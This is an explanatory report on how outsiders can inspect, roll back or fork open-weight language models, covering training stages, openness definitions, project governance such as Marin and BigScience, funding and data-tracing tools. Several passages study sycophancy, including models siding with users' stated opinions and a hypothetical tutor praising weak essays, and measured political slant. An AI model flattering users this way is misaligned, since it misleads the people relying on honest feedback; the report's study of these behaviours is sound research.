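# Community control over the behaviour of open AI models: inspection, rollback and forking

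## What is an open model, and what does it mean to fork one?

An open model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. The open models discussed here are language models, which predict how a stretch of text is likely to continue and are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A fork is a separately controlled line of development that starts from a copy of another model's weights. The word comes from software, where programmers who disliked a project's direction have long been free to copy its code and continue without the original maintainers.

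A chatbot's developer decides, mostly through the choice of training text and examples, how readily it agrees with its users, which requests it refuses and how it talks about immigration. Users of a closed model can ask the developer for something else, or leave. Forking matters because it lets other people make some of these choices for an open model. How much they can change depends on what the developer released alongside the weights and on the stage of training at which the behaviour arose.

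### From corpus to chatbot

SmolLM3, a small model with three billion weights, is a good one to follow through its training because its makers published nearly everything about it. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models, describes the training stage by stage in its announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025).

Pretraining came first. This is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Hugging Face trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days. Web pages fell from 85% of the mixture at the start to 63% at the end, while computer code rose from 12% to 24% and mathematics from 3% to 13%. Such choices largely determine a model's knowledge, which languages it writes well (six in this case) and how well it handles code. The result is a base model, which continues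 whatever text it receives and is not yet fit to hold a conversation.

A base model already has some habits of conduct. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Every base model they tested deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. What the pretraining text says about AI also affects a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, after four variants of a model went through the same later training, those whose pretraining text described AI favourably still behaved better than the baselines.

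The next stage, mid-training, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and on more specialised data. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens to lengthen the text it can take in at once, then on four passes over 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Mid-training mainly aims to improve a model's abilities, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long texts. Improving one ability can weaken another. Hugging Face found that SmolLM3 had become worse at long texts and traced the loss to the reasoning phase.

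Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SmolLM3's fine-tuning set held 1.8 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with its pretraining corpus. Where Hugging Face lacked examples of reasoning, it generated them with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The way SmolLM3 answers therefore comes partly from another developer's model.

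Preference training came next. It uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The method scores each answer by taking the probability that the model now gives it, dividing by the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and taking the logarithm of the result. A constant controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face took the "better" answers from Qwen3-32B and the "worse" ones from a much smaller Qwen model, so the "preferences" were not human rankings. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program or another model scores highly.

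*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on contested topics during post-training. Most of the change came early, from training on example answers. On immigration, one set of examples, drawn from real conversations with a chatbot, raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Another set, made up of synthetic tasks, barely changed that figure but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Preference training afterwards changed little, because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets mostly express the same views. It did shift the model when the researchers used pairs built to differ sharply in their values. The study did not cover pretraining, so it ranks only the later stages.

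In its last step, Hugging Face averaged the weights of the preference-trained model with those of a mid-training checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training), in a ratio of nine to one. This restored the lost performance on long texts.

The last layer, the system prompt, lies outside the weights. It is text that whoever runs the model places before each conversation. It can set a role, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects, and in SmolLM3 it also switches the reasoning mode on or off. Anyone running the model can replace it in a minute, but doing so doesn't remove the tendencies the model learned in training, which are stored in the weights.

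### How open is open?

People call very different releases "open". In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed on non-binding labels for these releases, ranging from weights under a restrictive licence to a release with all of its training data. The table shows those labels alongside the four degrees of openness that matter for control over behaviour.

| Degree | What outsiders receive | G7 label |
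|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers, through an interface to the developer's servers (an API) | None |
| Open weights | The weights and the code to run them | Weights Available AI if the licence restricts use, otherwise Open Weights AI |
| Fully open | Also the training code, data and recipes, and usually checkpoints | Open Source AI with Open Data, or Open Source AI where law or technical limits keep some data back |
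| Open development | Also the plans, failures and decisions, while training is under way | None |

Open development, as the Marin project practises it, concerns when work is shared as much as which files are shared. *The Smol Training Playbook* also describes the dead ends and breakdowns in SmolLM3's development, but Hugging Face published it after the training run, when outsiders could no longer influence the run.

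The best-known attempt to draw a line belongs to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from 2024, applies the name to a system whose terms of release let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, including to change its output, and share it, modified or not, for any purpose. Those freedoms are worth little without materials to work on, so the developer must also supply "the preferred form to make modifications", which consists of:

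- Data information: "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".
- Code: the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings.

The data clause is the contested one. It requires a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, with a list of where to find the public data and where to obtain, perhaps for a fee, the data that third parties hold. Press accounts have got this wrong. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, for example, said that training data "must be shared and disclosed". The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter than the text on one point. It says that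 developers must share data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on, though they need only describe data such as medical records. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, so a release can satisfy it in full and still leave outsiders with no earlier version to return to.

Few prominent models come close to meeting the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. The comparison is a little muddled, because the ten criteria printed with it come from the Initiative's older definition for software, so I would not treat it as a full audit. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, reached a similar result. It sorted forty open models by the G7's labels and put half under Weights Available, half under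 Open Weights and none under a more open label.

Fully open models exist, but they are scarce. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, which come with data and code, because it did not consider them competitive, and Mozilla praises the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus for releasing weights, data and training code. Such models are scarce because, as Baack and Odrozek observe in *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, developers once commonly shared large pretraining datasets but now rarely do, for fear of lawsuits and competitors.

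Critics still think the definition is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets the data stay secret "makes no sense". The Initiative replies that nobody programs a model the way people program an operating system, and that requiring full disclosure would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. The G7 took a position between the two, with the narrower exception shown in the table. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) still calls the question unresolved.

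### A copy that nobody can rebuild

Schneier's comparison with source code bears on what a fork can do. A programmer who forks a program can find the lines responsible for what she dislikes, rewrite them and compile the result, but a model's weights contain no such lines. In SmolLM3, three billion numbers jointly produce each answer. Researchers can detect and nudge some traits inside a model, but nobody can read through the weights and correct them by hand.

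People change a model by training it further. For example, the user slimed made *SmolLM3-3B-SFT* by training SmolLM3 on a dataset about algorithmic information theory. Such training can be short. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment, LIMA, in which a thousand good examples were enough to bring out strong abilities that a base model already had.

Having a model's weights does not let an outsider rebuild it. A contributor to the Initiative's forum, in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, imagined every copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanishing. He could recompile it at once from source, but if every copy of the Llama weights vanished, no outsider could make them again without the data and the code. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, likens open weights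 to a cake without its recipe, saying that one may add icing but cannot change what went into the batter.

The Initiative's reply is partly convincing. Researchers who modify a finished model often start from its weights, as the maker of a fork does, rather than from its training data. The weights may be all they need to change the model's tone or opinions. But someone who wants a model that never learned from a particular body of text has to pretrain it again without that text. Publishing the data makes this possible in principle, but pretraining still takes a lot of computation. SmolLM3, a small model, took about 221,000 chip-hours, and the Initiative concedes that even the original developers struggle to repeat a training run reliably. Most forks therefore inherit their pretraining from upstream, the developer whose weights they started from. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs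 Toward Openness* (2026) warns that where data and code stay private, upstream decisions become everyone else's defaults.

An unchanged copy of a model kept by someone other than the publisher is a mirror, not a fork. It preserves the model if the publisher deletes it. A pinned version is a setting in a user's software that keeps loading one exact release and ignores newer ones. Pinning prevents unexpected changes as long as some server still holds that release, but without a mirror, it can stop working without warning. A fork can't replace a mirror or a pin, because its maker may keep only the altered weights.

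### What a user group can do about flattery

Suppose a charity runs a writing tutor for adult learners on an open model, and after an update the tutor starts to praise weak essays. Researchers call this sycophancy. The charity can inspect the model, roll it back or fork it.

Inspection starts with giving both versions the same essays and comparing the replies. With weights alone, the charity can show that the flattery has grown but will struggle to learn where it came from. Checkpoints and training data can help trace the source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 at successive stages of training and counted how often it sided with an opinion that the user had stated. The base model did so in 71.4% of cases. The figure rose to 91.8% after training on example answers and stayed there through to release. Preference training, which is usually blamed,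 added nothing, so the example answers are the first place to look for a fix. The result does not hold for every model or every kind of flattery. In Olmo 3, the same score rose most in the final stage, and SmolLM3 itself got better over the course of its training at keeping a correct answer when the user objects. The charity would have to choose a test that matches its complaint.

Rolling back means reinstalling the version from before the update, which is possible only if somebody kept it. The tutor stops gushing but also loses whatever the update had improved. Going back further, to an earlier training checkpoint, would not help with a model like SmolLM3, because the checkpoint with the clearly lower score is the base model, which cannot serve as a tutor.

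A fork would let the charity keep the update and train a copy of it on new examples in which the tutor tells a learner plainly that the second paragraph does not work. The charity's teachers would write those examples, and so decide how frank the tutor can be before it discourages learners. They would also have to check that nothing else got worse, and repeat the work whenever they wanted to adopt a newer model. With a closed model behind an API, the charity could have asked for frankness in the system prompt, and used the old version for as long as the provider served it.

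## Who decides what an open model is trained to do?

A charity that forks its writing tutor can decide how the copy treats learners, but it starts from choices the upstream developer made. Whether outsiders had a say in those choices depends on who runs the project, and open models come from very different kinds of organisation.

### Five kinds of project

Most of what outsiders know about how these organisations work internally comes from interviews. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. To find projects, they searched Hugging Face for text-generating models that others had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 most downloaded. Community-run projects were missing from that list, so the researchers added projects they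 already knew of, which supplied 11 of the 17 interviewees. One researcher coded each transcript by theme and a second reviewed the coding.

A sample chosen this way shows how varied the arrangements are, but not how common each one is. The interviewees were insiders describing their own projects, and one of the paper's four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran one of the fourteen projects and coordinated another. An outsider whose contribution was not used might have described the process differently.

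The researchers sorted the projects into five types.

| Who runs it | Examples | Who has the last word | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | The company's staff | Requests and feedback, which the company may ignore |
| One research institute | Olmo (Ai2), SEA-LION (AI Singapore) | The institute | Partnerships, often under contract |
| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X (ten German organisations) | The partners, under a joint agreement | By becoming a partner |
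| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (SpeakLeash) | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it | Collecting data, rating text, running side projects |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BLOOM (BigScience, with Hugging Face) | Often the company | Working groups |

The paper's categories overlap. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere's non-profit arm, appears under both volunteer headings. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus, which has also written a charter for its model's conduct, belongs in the same category as OpenGPT-X.

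A neutral foundation can also host the project, an arrangement that Linåker and colleagues mention but did not study through interviews. The Linux Foundation's AI and data arm does this for the RWKV model. No single company then owns the project, but someone still has to choose the training data and obtain the chips.

Even the volunteer projects leave the main decisions to a few people. The founders of SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, decide how to train its Bielik models. Its volunteers built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey on toxic text. At EleutherAI, a small staff has the final say over the two software libraries that other developers rely on most, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users. The staff are happy to let a volunteer lead a new project when none of them is free.

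### Where outsiders get in

How much outsiders can do also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining they mostly supply materials. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, and speakers of languages that other models neglect were especially keen. Volunteers also annotate text, write tests in their own languages and report bugs. Few work on the model itself, because that takes rare skills and access to many chips. A developer at the SpeakLeash foundation doubted that Poland had many more people with the necessary expertise than the foundation already employed.

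Post-training is the most closed stage. Linåker and colleagues found little collaboration there beyond shared datasets, shared tests and occasional early access to unfinished models. Hugging Face, for example, gave an intermediate version of SmolLM to several startups and used their feedback before release. The researchers attribute the lack of collaboration to technical difficulty, commercial secrecy and how quickly teams iterate. This is a problem for community control, because much of a model's behaviour is settled during post-training.

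People who write training datasets also influence how models behave. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a set of example answers called Infinity Instruct, and within three months other developers had used it to post-train more than 130 models. Its writers helped shape how all of those models answer, though they had no part in any of the projects.

After release, anyone can fine-tune the model, test it or complain about it, and the developer may take this into account when preparing the next version.

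Linåker and colleagues call it striking that their interviewees hardly mentioned responsible practice or safety, apart from copyright and data licensing. This may partly reflect the interview questions, which were about collaboration, motives and governance. Still, when developers were asked who makes the decisions in their projects, they seldom mentioned decisions about what a model should refuse or how it should treat its users.

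### BLOOM and its thousand volunteers

The BigScience Workshop, which produced the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022, was one of the broadest attempts to involve outsiders before a model's release. The organisers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then opened the workshop to others. Over 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations joined. One organiser described writing personal invitations to people well outside the usual networks, such as in South America. The volunteers divided into working groups on data, modelling and running the project.

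BigScience trained its model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and only Hugging Face staff dealt with the machine's administrators. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full time, most of its staff took part in some way, and its chief scientific officer made the final decisions. The interviews by Linåker and colleagues describe something more like a large consultation with a company in charge, although their review of earlier work had listed BigScience as an example of informal, decentralised governance.

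Some people in the field thought even this was too much committee work. A developer at EleutherAI told the interviewers that the process took a lot of time, and that in such committees "it is not really about finding agreement. It is about finding compromise." The criticism is unsurprising, since EleutherAI prefers a small core team, and it concerns efficiency more than the quality of the committees' decisions. A slow compromise may be better than a quick answer from one office when deciding which text counts as offensive in dozens of languages. But somebody has to be able to settle disputes during a training run, because each day of it takes up supercomputer time.

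### Marin: training in public

David Hall and Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, started the Marin project in 2024 to develop models the way programmers develop open source software, with the work visible from the first day. Anyone can watch the work and propose changes, whereas BigScience gave volunteers places in working groups.

Under Marin's guidelines for contributors, any change to how the project builds a model is an experiment, and it follows a fixed path:

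1. Someone opens an issue, a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub. It describes the change, the scale of the test and the measurements to make, and it states a hypothesis or goal in advance. Scientists call this preregistration, and it makes it harder to claim afterwards that one expected whatever happened.
2. The proposer submits the code in a pull request, which is a request to merge new code into the project's shared code. It comes with a trial small enough for one local chip and a dry run that shows the likely cost of the full experiment.
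3. Reviewers examine the code and the result of the small trial.
4. If they approve, the full experiment runs, with a link that lets anyone follow its progress.
5. The team posts the results and analysis on the original issue.

Marin records its failures and unresolved questions as well as its successes. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* gives the team's conclusions from each test. One entry, on a filter that finds good web pages by their similarity to Stack Exchange posts, includes a note that the team should investigate further. In a retrospective on its model with eight billion weights, Marin acknowledges that nobody planned the training phases in advance and that the team changed course as deadlines moved and new data appeared. A similar retrospective on the 32-billion-weight model describes a breakdown during training and how the team fixed it.

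The largest test of this way of working began in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, to be pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Its architecture, data and predicted loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) were on GitHub, and a public dashboard tracked the run. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the non-profit that took Marin in a year after its start, called this the largest open and live training run in history.

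The team also extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller to forecast the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources, and published the forecast. A fixed benchmark helps because training loss depends partly on the data, and the team changed the data mixture during the run. Code, for example, is easier to predict than prose. Open Athena presented the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained. This makes the forecast a weaker test than a prediction that either a better or a worse score could disprove.

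*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks before the announced date. Two earlier Marin runs with the same general design had each finished within 1% of their target loss, and in early September Hall reported that the new run was matching its predictions and going "almost boringly well". The forecast and the loss curve are both public, so readers can check how the run went without relying on the team's account.

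A good forecast of this kind is evidence that the team understands its training process, but it doesn't indicate whether the finished assistant will flatter or lecture people. Those habits depend more on post-training, and Marin had done little of that until 2026.

Its first serious attempt was Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens. Version 0.1 came out on 29 October 2026, and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the team made it. They produced more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and design decisions behind each. The released version descends from a family of 14 models joined by 15 links. Each link represents training on example answers, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, a form of preference training, or the merging of two models' weights. A charity looking for the source of a bad habit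 could search these records, which few other models offer.

In the team's own ranking against similar models, Snowball averaged 8.13 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS averaged 8.93, where lower is better. The gap would have to be 4.14 to be statistically significant, so the two are statistically tied. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

### Commenting and deciding

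This openness does not give the public a vote. Hall credits the people behind the 535-billion run by name, so readers can see who decided what. Larry Dial led the choice of architecture and wrote the run's final specification. Will Held found most of the 20 trillion tokens of source text and ran the experiments that determined the final mixture. Open Athena employs everyone who works full time on Marin, a group of ten people by September 2026.

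Outsiders can comment on Marin's GitHub or Discord, propose code, enter a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, or use the project's "datashop" to upload a dataset that might give the models a new skill. Each contribution reaches a finished model only if someone on the team accepts it. The guidelines make one person responsible for getting the code for each issue merged, but don't specify who approves an experiment. Marin's maintainers expect an AI agent to help enforce the guidelines one day.

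According to Feuer, researchers unconnected with Open Athena or Stanford did not make major contributions to a release until Snowball, about two years after the project began. Harshit Varma, at Berkeley, used a new method of training on example answers to make Snowball better at tasks in a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, trained it to correct its own mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and a version specialised in coding. All three have uncommon skills, and someone without them, such as an adult-literacy teacher with views on whether models should flatter people, would find it much harder to contribute at that level.

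Whoever decides what counts as a better model also steers its behaviour, though less visibly. Most Snowball versions got worse on at least some tests, so the team needed a rule for choosing among them. It wrote a public evaluation policy that lists the benchmarks and the method of comparing models, and anyone can use it to audit the team's claims. If such a policy has no test for flattery, a version that flatters users more can be chosen even if nobody intended it.

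Critics can object earlier and more specifically when a model is developed openly than when it is only released once finished. Someone who dislikes a dataset can object while the team is still choosing it and can cite the experiment that led to the choice, although the team can still go ahead.

### Who pays for the chips

The 535-billion run depended on computing paid for by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Marin's earlier large models had run on chips that Google donated, so the team had to move its entire software system from Google's hardware to Nvidia's before starting.

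Dial describes how the terms of the gift shaped the model. The project had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 15 July and wanted the best possible model by December. That left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by the deadline than launching at once. The team chose a design mainly for how much of the chips' theoretical capacity it would use in training, and gave less weight to how efficiently it would learn or how fast it would run once trained. The team also avoided unfamiliar designs, because a failed run would have wasted its one chance.

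Open Athena's announcement mentions no conditions on what the model learns, and the constraints Dial describes concern engineering. A donor can still decide whether there will be a next model. The Huang grant supports Marin's computing for one year.

In 2026, prominent researchers left Ai2, the Seattle research institute that makes Olmo, and its board doubted whether the institute should keep paying for very large open models. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published by Interconnects, groups these departures with similar ones at Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Nobody can take back the Olmo models already published, so if Ai2 stopped training large models, people who rely on Olmo could keep adapting the last one for years. They would still have no say over whether a newer one appeared.

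Interconnects argues that only a consortium of companies can pay for open models near the frontier over the long term, and describes Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition as an attempt to start one with a single firm's money. A consortium would spread the cost and protect the work if one sponsor changed its mind. But its members would want models that suit their businesses, and might care more about code than about Javanese or adult literacy.

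Money also matters in post-training. Feuer reports that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers and build private software instead. Marin decided against this. A project that follows Marin has to write its own data, use answers generated by another developer's model, as Hugging Face did with Qwen, or stick to tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. No program can check whether a tutor was honest and kind about a weak essay. Community groups could write training data for that kind of behaviour, but they would need to pay people to do it.

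### The case for public money

If companies and donors decide which open models exist, taxpayers might do better to fund some themselves. Konwinski (2026) accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026), Stanford HAI called for fully open models that serve science and society.

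The word "commons" can be misleading, because a commons could supply plenty of data and computing while a small staff still made every decision about how a model behaves. Linåker and colleagues describe open collaboration as drawing on a public stock of material and returning the results to it. Open models already have commons of that sort, such as the web archive Common Crawl, which many developers use as a source of raw text. Shared computing is scarcer, though BLOOM was trained on a public supercomputer in France and Bielik on one in Poland, and shared decision-making is rarer still.

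Public funding has advantages beyond the money. Some developers in the interviews held that publicly funded work should belong to the public and be accountable to it. A public body can also bring rivals together. The National Library of Norway told the researchers that competing organisations had worked together through it because it was neutral. And a government may fund work on a language with too few speakers to interest a company.

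One objection to public funding is that control would pass from companies to the state. A ministry that pays for a national model might try to influence how the model describes the ministry, or a new government might want different answers about immigration. Public money already brings administrative constraints. OpenGPT-X's grant agreement fixed each partner's task in advance, and AI Singapore, which is based in a university, needs contracts for most outside contributions. Linåker and colleagues warn that funders' rules and complicated partnership agreements can easily stifle openness in public projects.

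The danger is greater in post-training than in pretraining. A government that pays for a base model influences which languages and subjects the model knows, but if it also pays for the example answers used in post-training, it can influence what the model tells people about politics. Since post-training costs far less, a state could fund the base model, publish everything, and leave universities, charities and newspapers to train their own assistants from it. BLOOM offers some evidence that the funder and the decision-maker can be separate, since the French state subsidised the supercomputer while Hugging Face and the working groups decided what to train. The state could still have refused supercomputer time for a successor, just as Marin's donor can decline to renew its grant.

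## What can outsiders find out about why a model behaves as it does?

When a developer publishes everything about a base model, universities and newspapers can build their own assistants from it and investigate why it behaves as it does. If the developer releases only some parts, how much outsiders can find out depends on which parts those are.

| Released part | What an investigator can do | What remains unknown |
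|---|---|---|
| Weights | Measure behaviour, and examine or alter the model's internal activity | Which text or stage of training produced the behaviour |
| Training data | Search for likely sources and count how often a view appears | Whether the model would behave differently without them |
| Checkpoints | Find when the behaviour first appears | What happened at that point to cause it |
| Recipes and code | Repeat a stage with one thing changed | Whether the result holds for other models |

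An investigator who has only a model's weights can ask the model the same question in many wordings. She can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while answering. If a probe can detect from those numbers that the user has stated an opinion, the numbers contain that information. The information may still have no effect on the answer, so researchers also alter the numbers and see whether the answer changes. These methods can explain how a model comes to flatter someone, but they cannot identify the training text that caused it.

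### Olmo 3 and its "model flow"

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in late 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, is among the easiest models to investigate. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published its "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, piece of data and dependency behind the finished models. Ai2's previous release, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also came with the full training data, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

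The pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, comes in three sizes. Ai2 first collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens from nearly ten billion documents, then drew the training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it. It also published a sample of about 150 billion tokens for cheaper experiments. Web pages make up 76% of the mix and academic PDFs nearly 14%.

Because both the pool and the mix are public, outsiders can see what Ai2 chose to favour. For example, it cut the web text by almost half and repeated the computer code about three times. Ai2 also sorted the web pages into 20 grades of quality and 24 topics, including politics. The classifiers it used are public, so an investigator could check whether the quality filter discarded more political writing of one kind than of another.

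The post-training data is also public, with separate sets for training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. An investigator who finds that a behaviour appeared during one of these stages can look directly at the data for that stage.

### Matching an answer to training text

Nobody can read six trillion tokens, so Ai2 built a search tool called OLMoTrace. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it takes an answer from the model and looks for the same words in the training data:

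1. The tool splits the answer into tokens and finds the stretches that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. The tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ), so long stretches and rare words give the smallest products. It keeps the smallest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
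3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with a standard search formula that rewards distinctive words shared with the question and answer, then colours them by relevance.

The search is fast because Liu and colleagues indexed the corpus in advance. Their index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the longest match is always next to where the phrase would go. In tests on Olmo 2, whose training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, tracing an answer of about 450 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

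*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of a model writing a short biography of Celine Dion. Phrases that match retrieved documents include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The survey overstates this result by describing it as identifying and attributing memorised content. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

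The warning is justified because Dion's birthplace appears on many web pages, and the model could have learned it from any of them, including pages that word it differently. A model can also produce a common phrase because it has learned how biographies are usually worded. The best match is often only loosely related to the answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top document's relevance from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

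Failing to find a match in the training data does not prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. Opinions are even harder to trace this way, because a model might learn a view on immigration, for example, from thousands of articles that share no distinctive phrase.

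To show that a text caused a behaviour, one has to know what the model would have done without it. The direct method is to train the model with and without the text and compare the results. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the difference that need less computation. *TRAK* (2023), for instance, tries to find the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. It tests its method on facts that a model gets right only after extra training on a known set of abstracts. According to Liu and colleagues, influence functions, the classic technique of this kind, need far too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

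### Tracing a political slant

Suppose a newspaper runs a question-and-answer service on the smaller Olmo 3 assistant, and readers complain that it always argues against tighter immigration rules. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) have already done much of the work the newspaper would need in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. Of the three model families they studied, Olmo 3 was the only one for which they had both the checkpoints and the post-training data.

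The newspaper should first establish that the slant exists. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each one to the model in six wordings, some of them reversed, under 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers each time, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Without the reversed wordings, a model that agrees with everything would seem to have firm views. Olmo 3 consistently opposed restrictive migration policy in these tests, but they don't show where that opinion came from, or how often it would affect an answer to a reader's question about, say, visa fees.

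The newspaper can next compare checkpoints to see at which stage of training the slant appeared. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model, the version trained on examples, the preference-trained version and the final assistant all leaned the same way on the eight policy issues, and differed only in how strongly. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction, though the evidence from the base model is weaker because base models follow instructions badly and many of their answers are inconsistent. If the base model had been neutral and the slant had appeared after training on example answers, the newspaper would have known which dataset to search.

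The third step is to search the data. Ceron and colleagues drew large random samples from each stage and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the Dolma 3 sample, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. In the example answers the ratio was 6.3 to 1, although fewer than 3% of those documents were political. Opposition to restrictive migration policy was also significantly stronger in the example answers than in the pretraining data. The newspaper could also paste the answers that readers complained about into OLMoTrace to find individual documents worth reading.

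These figures make the example answers a plausible cause, but they do not prove it. The views in each Olmo 3 dataset correlated closely with those of the model trained on it (0.91 to 0.96), but each correlation is based on only eight points, one per policy issue. The political views in different model families' pretraining datasets are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's views would probably correlate well even with a corpus it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their results show association, not cause.

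Only retraining could settle it, and they leave that to future work. The newspaper, or a university helping it, would start from the Olmo 3 base model and repeat the training on example answers three times: with all the data, without the suspect political examples, and without an equal number of examples chosen at random. The third run is a control, because removing any data, or just training again, can shift a model's answers a little.

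If the slant weakened only when the suspect examples were left out, those examples contributed to it, and the size of the drop would show by how much. That result would apply to this model and this training recipe, but it would not show that the examples were false or unfair, or what the assistant should say about immigration.

If the slant stayed, it might come from the base model. The labelling could also have missed much of the relevant text. In a test on news articles, the labelling models identified only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The slant might also come from examples that do not look political, like the synthetic tasks that shifted a Llama model's views on immigration in the study by Bhatia and colleagues.

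Even a clear result would apply only to the model at the end of that stage. The newspaper uses the final assistant, so the investigators would also have to repeat the preference training and reinforcement learning, and check that the slant did not return.

The cost of a run depends mostly on the training stage. Ettinger and colleagues report how long each stage took for the larger, reasoning version of Olmo 3, and suggest a price of $2 an hour for each H100 chip. On those figures, one run of each stage would cost roughly the following.

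| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining phase | 977,000 | $1.95 million |
| Mid-training | up to 18,400 | up to $37,000 |
| Training on example answers | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| Preference training | up to 1,150 | up to $2,300 |

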